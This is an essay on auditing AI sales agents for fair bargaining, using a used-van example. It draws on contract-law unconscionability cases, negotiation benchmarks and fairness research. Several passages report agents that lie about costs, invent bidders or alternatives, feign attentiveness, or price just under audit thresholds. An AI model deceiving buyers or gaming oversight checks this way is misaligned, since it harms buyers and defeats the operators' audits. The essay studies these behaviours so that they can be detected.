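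An auditor can test whether the buyer's argument affected the price by rerunning the conversation. He restores the agent to the point just before she mentioned the other van, replaces that remark with one about the weather, and compares the next offers. Since a language model's replies vary, he should run each version perhaps 50 times. If the average offer is $9,550 in both versions, her argument had no effect. If it is $9,550 after she mentions the other van and $9,700 after she mentions the weather, her argument lowered the average offer by $150. Nobody could do this with a human salesman, so in this respect an AI agent is easier to audit.

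A sincere agent will sometimes consider a buyer's point and rightly keep its price the same. For example, a buyer's dislike of the color doesn't justify a discount if the color is popular. The auditor should therefore test the agent with points that clearly bear on the price, and look at many sales. The auditor should also record how much the price changes, because otherwise an agent could pass by taking $20 off for a gearbox that needs a $900 repair.

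### Testing the reasons

The second check is whether the reasons the agent gave were true and were its actual reasons. According to Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, giving people reasons affects their sense of fairness separately from giving them a say. But MacCoun cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but explain nothing, for their own position. An auditor therefore can't rely on buyers to reject bad explanations.

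An auditor can check fairly easily whether a reason is true. If the agent says that the van costs $9,600 because of its low mileage, the auditor can look up the mileage in the vehicle file. Checking whether mileage was the actual reason for the price takes an experiment. The auditor adds 40,000 miles to the file, changes nothing else, and runs the negotiation again. If the price hardly falls, low mileage was not what made the van expensive. The auditor then restores the original mileage and has the buyer say that she needs a van by Monday. If the price rises by $600, the agent was charging for her urgency while giving mileage as the reason.

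Asking the agent why it chose the price is a poor substitute for testing its stated reasons, because it may produce another plausible reason that the auditor would also have to test.

An auditor should still worry about some reasons that are true and are the agent's actual reasons. For example, an agent might tell a buyer that it is charging her more because she sounds eager. That answer would pass this check, but whether the agent may set prices that way depends on the pricing rules.

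### Showing buyers the division

An agent can pass both checks and still rely on buyers not knowing how lopsided the deal is. The third check is whether buyers would accept the price if they knew how it divided the surplus.

An operator can't run this check on ordinary sales without revealing dealers' limits, and would have to guess buyers' limits. It can recruit test buyers and set a limit for each, for example by paying them a tenth of whatever they save below $10,000. A buyer who agrees to $9,600 earns $40, and one who refuses earns nothing. Before they decide, the operator tells half of them that the dealer would have accepted $6,000, so they are getting a tenth of the surplus.

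The price has to stay at $9,600 after the disclosure. If buyers could reopen the bargaining, almost anyone who learned of the $6,000 would ask for a lower price, even after an equal split, so the request would not show that they objected to the division. With the price fixed, a buyer who refuses gives up $40, so her refusal is good evidence that she does object to it.

The next table gives two invented results for the lopsided offer.

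| Share who accept $9,600 | Division hidden | Division disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Curt agent | 30% | 25% |
| Courteous agent, first result | 70% | 62% |
| Courteous agent, second result | 70% | 28% |

In the first result, courtesy still adds 37 points after buyers have seen the division. These buyers know their share when they accept the deal, and they apparently care about how the agent treats them, as Tyler and Lind would expect. In the second, courtesy adds only 3 points, so most of its effect depended on buyers not knowing their share.

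Research suggests that real results would fall somewhere in between. MacCoun describes experiments by Kees van den Bos and others in which having a say mattered less when people knew what others had received, or when they learned the outcome before the procedure, though it rarely stopped mattering. In a study by Skitka and Houston (2001), people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been.

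The disclosure check does not reveal whether the agent is sincere. If two agents send the same messages and charge the same price, buyers will react the same way to the division, even if only one agent was listening. The replay and the test of reasons are needed to tell those agents apart, but the disclosure check is still needed because neither of those tests shows whether the buyer understood what she gave up.

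An auditor can also learn more from a refusal after disclosure than from an acceptance. *We let those with more power keep it* (Young, 2025) describes a study of more than 3,000 people in the United States, who tended to think that whoever had the stronger bargaining position should get the better deal. Some test buyers may therefore accept a tenth of the surplus because they think a dealer who doesn't need to sell soon deserves the rest. Wilkinson-Ryan's findings are a reason to show test buyers the division before they agree, since afterwards they may defend the deal because they agreed to it.

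Dealers also should not conclude from these results that a disclosure notice would solve the problem. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) argues that disclosures can hurt people, contrary to the common view, because they can leave decisions unchanged while altering how others judge the harm. If the agent's first message mentioned the dealer's usual margin, buyers might ignore it and still pay $9,600, and anyone who later heard their complaints might blame only the buyers.

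### Learning courtesy from sales figures

An agent can learn to use courtesy this way without anyone designing it to. Suppose a dealer fixes the price at $9,600 and trains his agent by rewarding it for every accepted offer. If polite conversations succeed 70% of the time and curt ones 30%, training will favor politeness. It will also favor thanking buyers for their views, whether or not the agent uses those views, because the reward is the same either way.

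If the agent also chooses the price, a dealer would more likely reward profit than acceptance alone, which would teach the agent to sell cheaply. The agent would then move toward the most profitable combination in the table, courtesy at $9,600. The dealer may never have mentioned manners in his instructions, and he could truthfully say that he never told the agent to manipulate anyone.

The closest experimental evidence is in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where training on profit made agents better bargainers but less honest. This shows that rewarding results can change conduct that the reward does not measure. It does not show that agents learn to pretend to listen. Testing that would require measuring how the effect of a buyer's arguments on the offers changed during training.

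An operator can measure how training changed its own agent by replaying the same conversations with the trained agent and a copy saved before training. If the trained agent thanks buyers twice as often but lowers its price half as much in response to their arguments, it has learned to seem attentive without listening. The operator can also reward a test sale only if the buyer accepts after seeing how the deal divides the gains. The agent would then gain little from courtesy that works only on buyers who don't know what they are giving up.

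## Combining the two standards, as contract law does

An auditor has to look at both the process and the division of gains to catch an agent that uses courtesy to sell at a lopsided price. Courts do this when they decide whether a bargain is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Judges disagree about how much each part should count, and anyone writing a standard can learn as much from their mistakes as from their method.

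### What Leff found in one clause

By the end of 1966, 49 legislatures had adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, an American model law on sales and other business dealings. Under its section 2-302, a court that finds a contract or clause unconscionable may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit the clause's effect. The section does not define "unconscionable".

Leff (1967), in *Unconscionability and the Code*, sorted the older defenses against a contract into two groups. Fraud and duress concern how the parties reached the agreement, while illegality concerns what they agreed to. A contract signed at gunpoint fails because one party was forced to sign. If owning horses is illegal, a contract to sell one fails even if the bargaining was fair. Leff called misconduct in the bargaining "procedural unconscionability" and bad terms "substantive unconscionability".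 In the van sale, the invented bidder is a procedural problem, and the $9,700 price, if there is anything wrong with it, is a substantive one.

He complained that section 2-302 didn't make clear whether a judge should look for one kind, the other or both. An early draft from 1941 was clearer on one point, because it protected terms that both sides had deliberately bargained over. If they had haggled over every clause and one side had won each time, the contract would have stood, however hard it was on the loser. Today that rule would benefit a dealer whose AI offers to discuss every clause.

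A 1964 New Hampshire case shows how a vague standard can distort a judgment about price. A couple agreed to pay $1,759 for windows, a door and work on their walls, which came to $2,568.60 with five years of financing. The court accepted a lawyer's calculation that subtracted the salesman's $800 commission from the price and valued the goods and work at $959, and it concluded that the couple were paying far too much. Leff points out that, on this reasoning, sales staff's wages could never count toward a fair retail price. The court also never worked out the interest rate, which was a little over 18% a year and in line with what many states allowed. Leff thought a judge who had to compare the price with a stated percentage would probably have examined the figures.

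### Mrs. Williams's stereo

The best-known American case on unconscionability is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Starting in 1957, Williams bought household goods in installments from a store in Washington. The printed contract spread each payment over everything she still owed, so she could not finish paying for any item until she had paid for all of them. In April 1962 she owed $164 and bought a stereo for $514.95. After that, only about a quarter of each payment would go toward the older goods. When she stopped paying, the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

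The store knew how little she could afford. The back of the stereo contract listed her social worker's name and her monthly government payment of $218, on which she was supporting seven children.

A lower court condemned the store's conduct but found no legal ground for helping Williams. The D.C. Circuit held that courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party together with terms that unreasonably favor the other. To judge whether the buyer had a meaningful choice, a court should consider whether she had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, or whether the seller hid them in fine print. The court added in a footnote that a one-sided bargain is itself evidence that the parties were unequal. It did not decide whether Williams's contract was unconscionable, and sent the case back to the trial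 court to establish the facts.

Leff thought the process was plainly bad but could not tell which part of the bargain the court objected to. The court may have objected to the clause on payments, but only one of the 37 jurisdictions with statutes on installment sales banned such clauses. Or it may have objected to the sale of a luxury to a woman on welfare, though Leff doubted that any legislature would openly forbid that. An auditor who fails a deal should therefore record which term was at fault and what it was compared with.

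### More of one, less of the other

In the California Supreme Court case *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000), two employees had agreed, as a condition of their jobs, to take any claim of wrongful dismissal to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employer accepted no such limit on its own claims. The agreement also limited what the employees could recover to the wages they lost between dismissal and the arbitrator's award. The court refused to enforce any part of the agreement. The employer had offered to make the duty to arbitrate mutual, but only after dismissing the employees, and this offer did not cure the agreement. Similarly, a dealer should not pass an audit by offering a refund after the auditor contacts it.

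According to *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc* on the legal study site Casebriefs, the test for unconscionability has a procedural and a substantive part, and both are required. The procedural part is "oppression" or "surprise" due to unequal bargaining power, and the substantive part is an overly harsh or one-sided result. Courts weigh the two on a sliding scale, so they need less evidence of an unfair process when the terms are harsher, and vice versa. The court confirmed this approach in 2024, according to PastPaperHero's *Ramirez v. Charter Commc'ns, Inc*.

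To illustrate the scale with invented numbers (courts use none), suppose a judge rates the unfairness of the process and of the terms from 0 to 10 each, and refuses to enforce the contract if the ratings total at least 10 and neither is 0. If the terms are rated 8, the judge would refuse with a process rating of only 2. But the judge would not refuse if the terms were perfectly fair, even with a process rating of 10.

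This makes the scale unsuitable for an AI negotiator unless it is changed. The agent that lies about a rival bidder and then sells the van for $8,000 would pass, because its price is fair. The honest sale at $9,700 would also pass if the process had no fault. Courts can require both kinds of unfairness because they have separate rules against fraud. A standard for an agent must include its own ban on lying that applies at every price.

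Californian courts have mostly applied the sliding scale in one direction. *Sliding Scales of Justice* reports that they have generally looked for significantly unfair terms before intervening, though recent cases suggest a change. The paper argues that a bad enough process, or bad enough terms, should sometimes be enough alone for a court to intervene.

### Two clicks and a hearing in Amsterdam

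The Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) concerned a Toronto man who delivered food for Uber. To start work, he had clicked "I agree" twice on a contract of about 14 pages. The contract required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration in Amsterdam, for an upfront fee of about US$14,500. This fee did not appear in the contract. He earned $400 to $600 a week before expenses.

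Seven of the nine judges held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable. Their test required unequal bargaining power, which left one side unable to protect its interests adequately, and a resulting improvident bargain, which unduly advantaged the stronger side or disadvantaged the weaker one. Uber had argued for a stricter test, under which the stronger side must also have knowingly exploited the weaker one. The majority rejected this because accidental exploitation harms the weaker party just as much. Similarly, if a dealer trains his agent to maximize profit and never learns that it charges confused buyers the most, those buyers are harmed as much as if he had known.

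The majority also distinguished two common reasons people cannot protect themselves. Some do not understand the terms, and a court should then ask whether those terms defeat their reasonable expectations. Others are desperate, like a captain who needs rescue at sea. Almost any deal improves a desperate person's position, so a court should look at how much the other side gained, for instance by comparing the price with the usual market price. More information would help a van buyer who does not know what vans sell for, but would do little for one who must have a van by Monday.

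*Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, calls the result predictable given the steep upfront costs. The reasoning was more controversial. Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied the driver access to justice. He objected that the majority had expanded unconscionability without meaningful guidance on how to apply it. Justice Côté dissented and would have respected the agreement to arbitrate.

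### Bad arithmetic and lost credit

The New Hampshire case supports the objection that courts are poor judges of price. They see one sale at a time, and one side may argue badly or not at all. The seller in that case filed no brief on appeal.

Part of the reply is Leff's own suggestion that a fixed-percentage rule is not hard to draft. He cites Louisiana's code, which set a line at half the value. Used vans are also easier to price than home repairs, because many similar ones are sold. The remedy matters too, because a court that misjudges a price may destroy a valid contract and so has reason to act only in extreme cases. A marketplace operator that only asks for an explanation can accept more mistakes.

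Such caution leaves many people unprotected. According to *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, courts typically reject claims that standard clauses excusing a business from liability are unconscionable. A court would probably enforce the van sale at $9,700 too. If similar vans sell for $8,000, a threshold of twice the value would not affect the dealer until the price reached $16,000.

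Another objection is that protection can leave weaker parties without a deal. Judge Danaher, who dissented in Williams's case, wrote that many people on welfare need credit, and that some businesses sell to them at high risk and set prices to cover it. Leff similarly wondered how many sailors could still get credit at a reasonable price when English judges treated them as unable to look after themselves.

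Suppose one in five van buyers on credit defaults, and each default costs the dealer $6,000 (invented figures). He loses an average of $1,200 per buyer, so he may need to charge $9,200 for an $8,000 van. If a rule capped the price at $8,400, he would have good reason to stop lending to these buyers. A rule that let him charge $9,200 after explaining why would let them decide whether to buy. But Danaher's objection is weaker against hidden terms, since a store can cover its risk with a higher price that the customer can see. Danaher also acknowledged that the decision's effect on credit was a matter of speculation, so his worry is a reason to measure how often sellers refuse credit rather than to do nothing.

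### When software reaches the agreement

Some legal writing on AI agents covers whether and how their agreements bind anyone. *Consensus ad Artificialis* addresses this question for contracts that electronic devices appear to negotiate. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin warns in *Agentic commerce* that AI agents can bind people to contracts, often without those people knowing or approving the terms.

That makes it harder to apply the test from Williams's case. If a buyer's agent reads the whole contract and accepts $9,700 within two seconds, it is unclear whether the buyer herself had a reasonable opportunity to understand it. The dealer will say that the agent's knowledge counts as hers, as a human agent's often does, and she will say that nobody asked her. A standard can avoid this dispute by requiring the buyer to confirm any unusual price herself.

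Pasquale and Carter (2025) address fairness more directly in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, which discusses how to prevent biased agents and asymmetric bargains when automated agents act for consumers. Both problems can arise in one sale, because a buyer's agent that secretly favors the dealer may follow every rule in its messages and still accept a terrible price. Comparing that price with prices in other sales could reveal the problem when the transcript does not.

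Vaughn reports in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* that the American Arbitration Association has argued that existing contract and agency law is ill-equipped for autonomous agents, and warned that courts will impose their own rules. The association is the largest private provider of dispute resolution services, so it has an interest in the subject. Even so, a dealer with a written standard and records of following it will be better placed to defend a sale than one with neither.

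### A price that triggers stronger duties

The rules on honesty, information, terms and time should apply to every sale the van agent makes. If the price is far above what similar vans sell for, the agent should also have to do more before the buyer can accept. This follows the idea in Williams's case that a one-sided bargain is evidence of inequality. An unusual price is a good reason to check whether something went wrong, though it does not prove that anything did.

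Suppose five similar vans recently sold for $7,600, $7,800, $8,000, $8,200 and $8,400. The median is $8,000. All the figures and thresholds here are invented.

| Total price | Amount above the median | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $8,800 | 10% or less | Follow the ordinary rules. |
| $8,801 to $9,600 | More than 10%, up to 20% | Show the buyer the five prices, explain the difference, get her own confirmation and keep the offer open for 72 hours. |
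| Above $9,600 | More than 20% | Do all of this and have a person review the offer before she can accept. |

An offer of $9,700 is about 21% above the median, so it triggers all of these duties. The agent might say that similar vans have sold for $7,600 to $8,400 and that this one costs more because it has a new gearbox. The reviewer checks that the five vans are similar and that the file contains an invoice for the gearbox. The reviewer's pay must not depend on sales. If the reason is false, the offer goes back to the agent. If the information is accurate and the buyer still wants the van after 72 hours, she may buy it for $9,700.

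She may well refuse. If the five prices lead her to another van at $8,000, the most she will pay for this one drops from $10,000 to $8,500, since its lower mileage is worth an extra $500 to her. The dealer then has to lower his price by at least $1,200 to sell to her. The disclosure can limit the price without anyone setting it.

The 72-hour wait would hurt the buyer who needs a van by Monday. She should be able to waive it, but not the disclosure. Since she might accept almost any price, the rule should also cap what she pays, for example at the highest comparable price, $8,400, plus any extra cost the dealer can document. This follows the Canadian majority's approach to desperate parties. The dealer would still get $2,400 more than the wholesaler would pay him, so he would have little reason to turn her away. Some buyers will falsely claim to be in a hurry, but they can gain only a price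 near the top of the normal range.

California's courts allow something similar for wage disputes. The state has its own hearing procedure for wage claims, and in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho*, Justice Corrigan restates the rule that workers can agree to give up that procedure if the arbitration that replaces it is accessible and affordable. An unusual term can therefore be enforced if the process around it is good enough.

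For an agent that buys from the public, such as the voice bot in India, the trigger has to be a low price instead of a high one. The standard should also base the comparison on prices at the time of the offer, as the Canadian majority did for improvident bargains. The agent would save the five prices with the offer, and a fall in van prices a month later would not turn a proper sale into a breach.

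If the agent skips a step, the remedy can follow the options in section 2-302. If the only fault is an unexplained service plan, the dealer should cancel the plan and refund what the buyer paid for it. If the agent never showed her the comparable prices, she should be able to return the van.

### The same sales under three standards

The next table compares the combined rule with the two standards applied separately. As before, the procedural standard forbids deception and the distributive standard requires a roughly equal split.

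| Sale | Procedural alone | Distributive alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $8,000 | Met | Met | Met |
| Honest, $9,700, no extra steps | Met | Breached | Breached |
| Honest, $9,700, all extra steps | Met | Breached | Met |
| Invented bidder, $9,700 | Breached | Breached | Breached |
| Invented bidder, $8,000 | Breached | Met | Breached |

Only the combined rule treats the honest sale at $9,700 differently depending on what the buyer knew when she accepted. The EU's exemption for plainly worded prices is closer to the procedural standard.

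An auditor can also apply the combined rule without knowing either side's limit. Because the rule ignores those limits, it cannot detect every lopsided division. Suppose a buyer's limit is $8,600 and she pays $8,400 to a dealer who would have accepted $6,000. She gets $200 of a $2,600 surplus, about the same share as the original buyer gets at $9,700. The trigger does not apply because $8,400 is an ordinary price. The rule suits someone who mainly wants to stop agents from profiting when buyers do not know the market, but it is too weak for someone who believes that each buyer deserves half the surplus.

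### Comparables, campers and $8,799

The rule depends on good comparables, and the dealer has an incentive to pick his own most expensive sales, which would make the median too high to be a useful benchmark. Even if the comparables are chosen fairly, the agents' own prices can push the median up. If every agent charges 10% above it, the median rises from $8,000 to $8,800 at the next update and to $9,680 at the one after that, so a price of $9,700 would no longer trigger the rule. The operator should choose the comparables, include sales by people who did not use these agents, and investigate if the median rises much faster than van prices elsewhere.

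Local prices can mislead too. Leff observed that if all the stores a person knows about offer the same terms, they are effectively a monopoly for her. Comparing her deal only with other sales in her neighborhood would then make an exploitative price look normal. It is better to compare prices across a wider area, allowing for delivery costs.

Unusual goods may have no comparable sales. A van that its owner has converted into a camper could be worth $9,000 to one buyer and $20,000 to another. The operator could add the invoices for the conversion to the price of an ordinary van, but buyers might not value the work at what it cost. When there are fewer than five similar sales, the agent should say so and give the buyer 72 hours. Human review would be worth its cost for an expensive camper but probably not for an old bicycle.

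The most predictable failure is an agent that charges $8,799, which avoids the extra duties. The buyer then pays $799 more than the median without seeing the other prices. An agent trained on profit could arrive at this price without being told to. The operator can check for this by plotting all the sales, since a cluster just below $8,800 and a gap just above it would be suspicious. The agent could also move part of the price into a service plan, so the trigger has to apply to the total the buyer will pay.

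One remedy is to vary the threshold at random between, say, 5% and 15% above the median, and reveal it only after the agent has made its offer. The agent cannot then price just below the threshold, but dealers will complain that they do not know the rule in advance. Unconscionability draws a similar complaint, although here dealers would at least know the range. A simpler remedy is to show every buyer the comparable prices and use the threshold only to trigger extra time and review. Some buyers will stop reading a notice that appears in every sale, but the agent can no longer keep the prices from them by charging $8,799.

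## Testing an agent against the written standard

Once an operator has settled on rules for the van agent, it has to check whether the agent follows them. It is better to start with test buyers whose limits the tester has chosen than with real sales, where the tester doesn't know the buyers' limits and mistakes cost people money.

### Buyers whose limits the tester knows

Suppose the tester gives the buyer a maximum price of $10,000 and the dealer's agent a minimum of $6,000. If the van sells for $9,520, the buyer gets $480 of the $4,000 surplus, or 12%. The tester should vary both limits so that an agent can't pass by always charging the same price. Some pairs of limits should leave no surplus. If the buyer's maximum is $5,500 and the agent's minimum is still $6,000, an agent that makes a sale has either gone below the dealer's minimum or persuaded the buyer to pay more than $5,500.

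*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models. Each model negotiated 1,800 times with a program that had a hidden limit, and a deal was possible in two thirds of the negotiations. When a deal was possible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached one 99.3% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 99.9%. But Opus took an average of 70% of the surplus in its deals, while Doubao took 52%. *TERMS-Bench* counts a larger share as better performance, but an auditor who wants to protect the counterpart can use the same figures to see that Opus left the counterpart an average of 30% and Doubao 48%.

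Repeating the test for 11 of the models with price histories of 831 Amazon products hardly changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.90), so artificial prices can give a reasonable idea of which agents take the most.

The program is less useful for testing honesty or courtesy. It accepts or rejects an offer based on the price, its own urgency, the time left and how the agent has been making concessions, so the agent would gain nothing by inventing another bidder. The tester therefore also needs human buyers, whom an agent can charm or deceive, and can pay them a share of what they save, as in the disclosure check. The program can run thousands of negotiations cheaply, and a few hundred with people can reveal problems it misses.

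The tester should use the agent exactly as dealers will run it, including any extra training. In one training run in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a small model learned to sell for profit. Its average price rose above the buyer's limit, and the buyer, an untrained copy of the model, lost money on average. In an example from another run, the agent's offers went beyond what the other side could profitably accept, but its bland, pleasant messages barely changed, so someone reading only the messages would have missed the problem.

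### Reading the transcripts

The tester next checks each conversation against each rule. Knowing the limits also lets him tell whether a claim like "$9,600 is our lowest price" is true. In one negotiation in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misrepresented its cost twice, once by naming a lowest price about $1 above its real limit. A reader who didn't know the limit could have taken this for honest bargaining.

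Agents also make up alternatives to a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented claims about what they could do if the talks failed, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often. The tester can give the van agent a file with a single wholesale offer of $6,000. If the agent then tells a buyer that a wholesaler will pay $9,000, the tester knows it made up the figure.

A program can check the time rules by looking for offers that expired within 24 hours and for messages sent while the buyer was thinking. Unanswered questions are harder to find automatically. The tester can have test buyers ask the same five questions in every conversation, such as whether the van has been in an accident, and write down beforehand what a complete answer to each contains.

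He should also create situations in which the agent would gain by breaking a rule. Some test buyers can start to leave, ask for an hour to think, or mention that they need a van by Monday. An agent that lies only when it is about to lose a sale will look honest if every test buyer is easy to please.

With thousands of transcripts, the tester will probably need a language model to search for false statements, and people to check its work. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 conversations and people confirm 40 of them. They then read 100 of the 950 conversations the model passed and find two more with lies. That suggests the model missed about 19, so the agent lied in roughly 59 conversations, or 6%, compared with the 4% found by checking only the flagged ones.

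Small tests can easily miss an agent that lies only occasionally. If it lies in 6% of conversations, there is a 29% chance that 20 conversations contain no lie and a 5% chance that 50 contain none. Even 300 conversations without a lie are compatible with a rate of about 1%. A certificate should therefore include the number of conversations tested, not just the conclusion that the agent is honest.

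### Reporting every buyer's share

Two agents can each leave buyers an average of 45% of the surplus but treat them very differently. One might leave every buyer 45%, while the other leaves half the buyers 85% and the rest 5%. The tester should report the median, the share that the worst-off tenth of buyers received, and how many buyers paid more than their limit.

The tester should count failed sales separately. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes agents that transfer value to the other side from those that destroy it, for example through delay. An agent that never goes below $9,000 loses every buyer with a lower limit. If the tester leaves those buyers out, the agent looks more generous than it is.

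Averages over both roles can also mislead. *Used Car Salesbots?* plots each model's gain averaged over the buyer and seller roles, and for all five models this is about half the surplus. It had to be, because each model bargained with a copy of itself and one copy's loss was the other's gain. The tester needs to see the buyers' shares separately.

He should then compare groups of buyers, such as first-time buyers or people writing in a second language. Suppose the second-language buyers get a median of 30% and the others 47%. In real sales, the buyers' limits or alternatives might explain the gap, but if he has assigned the limits at random, it must come from how the buyers and the agent bargain. To test whether wording alone matters, he can have a simulated buyer make the same points in fluent and in broken English. He should choose the groups before he sees the results, because with 20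 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

### An honest agent and a generous one

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 sales with each of two agents, always with limits of $6,000 and $10,000. The results are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a false statement | 0% | 6% |
| Buyers' median share of the surplus | 12% | 45% |
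| Median price | $9,520 | $8,200 |
| Procedural standard: no deception | Met | Breached |
| Distributive standard: median share of 40% to 60% | Breached | Met |
| Combined rule | Met only if A took the extra steps for high prices | Breached |

Agent A ranks first under a procedural standard, and agent B ranks first under a distributive one. The typical buyer would pay $1,320 less to agent B, but agent B told 60 of its buyers something false. Agent A's median price is 19% above the $8,000 median for similar vans, so the combined rule's extra steps apply to agent A.

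The tester should look at the 60 deceived buyers separately. If their median share is 10%, agent B is using lies to take most of the surplus from a few people, and the overall median hides this. If their median is also 45%, the lies may have gained the dealer little.

The operator could fix agent B by blocking any message that mentions a bid missing from the log. The tester would then have to repeat all the tests, because an agent that can no longer invent bidders may hold out for higher prices instead. Agent A needs a different fix, such as a reference price.

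### The same gains from different bargaining

Agents may reach similar results in different ways even when nobody lies. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and $1. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both could gain if the first traded blue chips for the second's green ones. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that updated their estimates of the other players' values after each response.

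In the version with three colors, people realized 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o realized 62%. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes five chips for one. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other Bayesian agents often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents realized 74% to 80% of the possible gains across the versions of the game.

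GPT-4o's generosity did little harm to its groups, because whatever one copy gave away another received. A buyer could lose a lot if her GPT-4o agent faced a seller that bargained like the Bayesian agents. This is a prediction, since Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, but it is a good reason to test an agent against several kinds of counterparts. The players also couldn't write to each other, so the study compares their offers but not their honesty. The language models it tested date from 2024.

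### Watching real sales

Once the agent sells to the public, the operator no longer knows the buyers' limits, but it can compare the prices of matched items, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. No two used vans are identical, so the operator should match them by model, age, mileage, condition, region and month of sale.

Suppose buyers in 200 matched pairs paid an average of $8,700 to the agent and $8,300 to human salesmen. The $400 difference gives the operator a reason to look further, but it doesn't show how the surplus was divided in either group, and the division may be lopsided in both. A sudden rise after a software update is more useful, because the operator can rerun the assigned-limit tests on both the old and new versions.

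Matched prices cover only completed sales. If the new version drives away buyers with low limits, the operator should see a change in how many people leave without a van. The operator can also send buyers to the old or new version at random, which avoids the risk that the two versions attract different buyers.

The operator should also keep checking transcripts of real conversations. If the agent states the dealer's lowest price in 1% of test conversations but 5% of real ones, real buyers are probably doing something that the test buyers didn't. The tester can add it to the next round of tests.

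### What a survey can add

Buyers' experiences are worth measuring, and an established questionnaire lets us compare agents. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed the Subjective Value Inventory in *What do people value when they negotiate?* after asking 103 students, community members and practitioners what they valued in negotiations. It has 16 questions, four each on how people feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. Answers to the process questions were closely related to answers to Colquitt's questions on procedural fairness. The inventory also covers feelings that aren't about fairness, since a buyer may be unhappy with how she bargained even if the agent treated her well.

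In a test with 104 business students, Curhan and colleagues compared the students' questionnaire answers with the points each had earned. Students who earned more felt better about the outcome, but their points were not significantly related to how they felt about themselves, the process or the relationship. A high total score on the questionnaire can therefore come mostly from questions that have little to do with the price.

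Like other measures of satisfaction, the inventory can't show whether the price was good or whether the agent told the truth. Its questions about the relationship may also mean something different to a buyer who has dealt only with software, since the research was on negotiations between people.

Repeat business is no better evidence of a good price. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, studied people who negotiated twice. Their good feelings after the first round predicted whether they wanted to deal with the same person again, but their economic results did not.

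The tester can check how well survey ratings reflect buyers' shares by surveying test buyers whose shares he knows. If buyers who got 12% rate the outcome as highly as those who got 45%, the operator shouldn't use real buyers' ratings to judge prices. The survey would still help the operator detect when an agent leaves people feeling foolish or badly treated.

### A formula for equal influence

One might try to measure the fairness of a process with a single number instead of checking many duties. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines procedural fairness as equal influence over a group's choices. The paper studies a series of decisions that affect everyone in the group, with rewards that a program has to learn.

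Suppose three housemates order dinner together every night. Two enjoy only Thai food and the third enjoys only pizza. If they have equal influence, each chooses dinner on a third of the nights and must choose a favorite, so they order Thai on two nights out of three. To give everyone equal enjoyment, they would order each food on half the nights. To maximize total enjoyment, they would order Thai every night.

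The fairness score is the proportion of choices that can be credited to housemates as their favorites, with no housemate getting credit for more than a third. If they order Thai half the time, the two Thai lovers get credit for only 1/2 of the choices instead of their full 2/3. The pizza lover gets the full 1/3, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Caiata and colleagues prove that in some cases no policy can be perfect on both equal influence and equal outcomes.

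They also compared policies in 7,776 simulated cases. Policies that pursued outcomes averaged between 0.67 and 0.87 on equal influence, while the equal-influence policy scored 0.98 on equality of outcomes. They conclude that equal influence makes outcomes only slightly worse. But the policy that only maximized total benefit scored 0.97 on equality of outcomes, so this measure hardly distinguishes the policies.

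The definition gives a strange result for the van. If the options are prices from $6,000 to $10,000, the buyer's favorite is $6,000 and the dealer's is $10,000. Equal influence would require a coin toss between those two prices, so one side would always get the whole surplus. A certain price of $8,000 would score zero because it is nobody's favorite. Caiata and colleagues accept this result because they hold that a good compromise can't replace having one's first choice count. Their view makes more sense for housemates who eat together every night than for a single sale. The score also doesn't cover lies or deadlines, so an auditor of the van agent would still need the separate checks.

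### Rating the rules

The table rates the main rules for the van agent on the four tests of a usable standard. The price rules that rate best don't use the buyer's limit, so they can't guarantee her an equal split.

| Rule | Can an author state it exactly? | Can the agent apply it? | Can an auditor check it in real sales? | Is it hard to meet in appearance only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | | | | |
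| Mention only real bids | Yes | Yes, if the log is accurate | Yes, with the log and the bidder | Yes, if the auditor contacts bidders |
| List safety faults and costly defects | Yes | Only if the dealer has inspected the van | Yes, with the file and an inspection | Partly: the dealer can inspect carelessly |
| State the total price | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the contract | Mostly: the buyer may repeat it without understanding |
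| Keep offers open for 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, from dated messages | Mostly: the agent may still press her to decide |
| Respond to the buyer's points | Partly | Yes | Only by replaying conversations | No: the agent can thank her and change nothing |
| Treat the buyer with respect | Partly | Yes | Partly: readers may disagree | Partly: pressure can be polite |
| **Division** | | | | |
| Split the actual surplus equally | Yes | No: the buyer's limit is private | No, only in tests with assigned limits | No: either side can misstate its limit |
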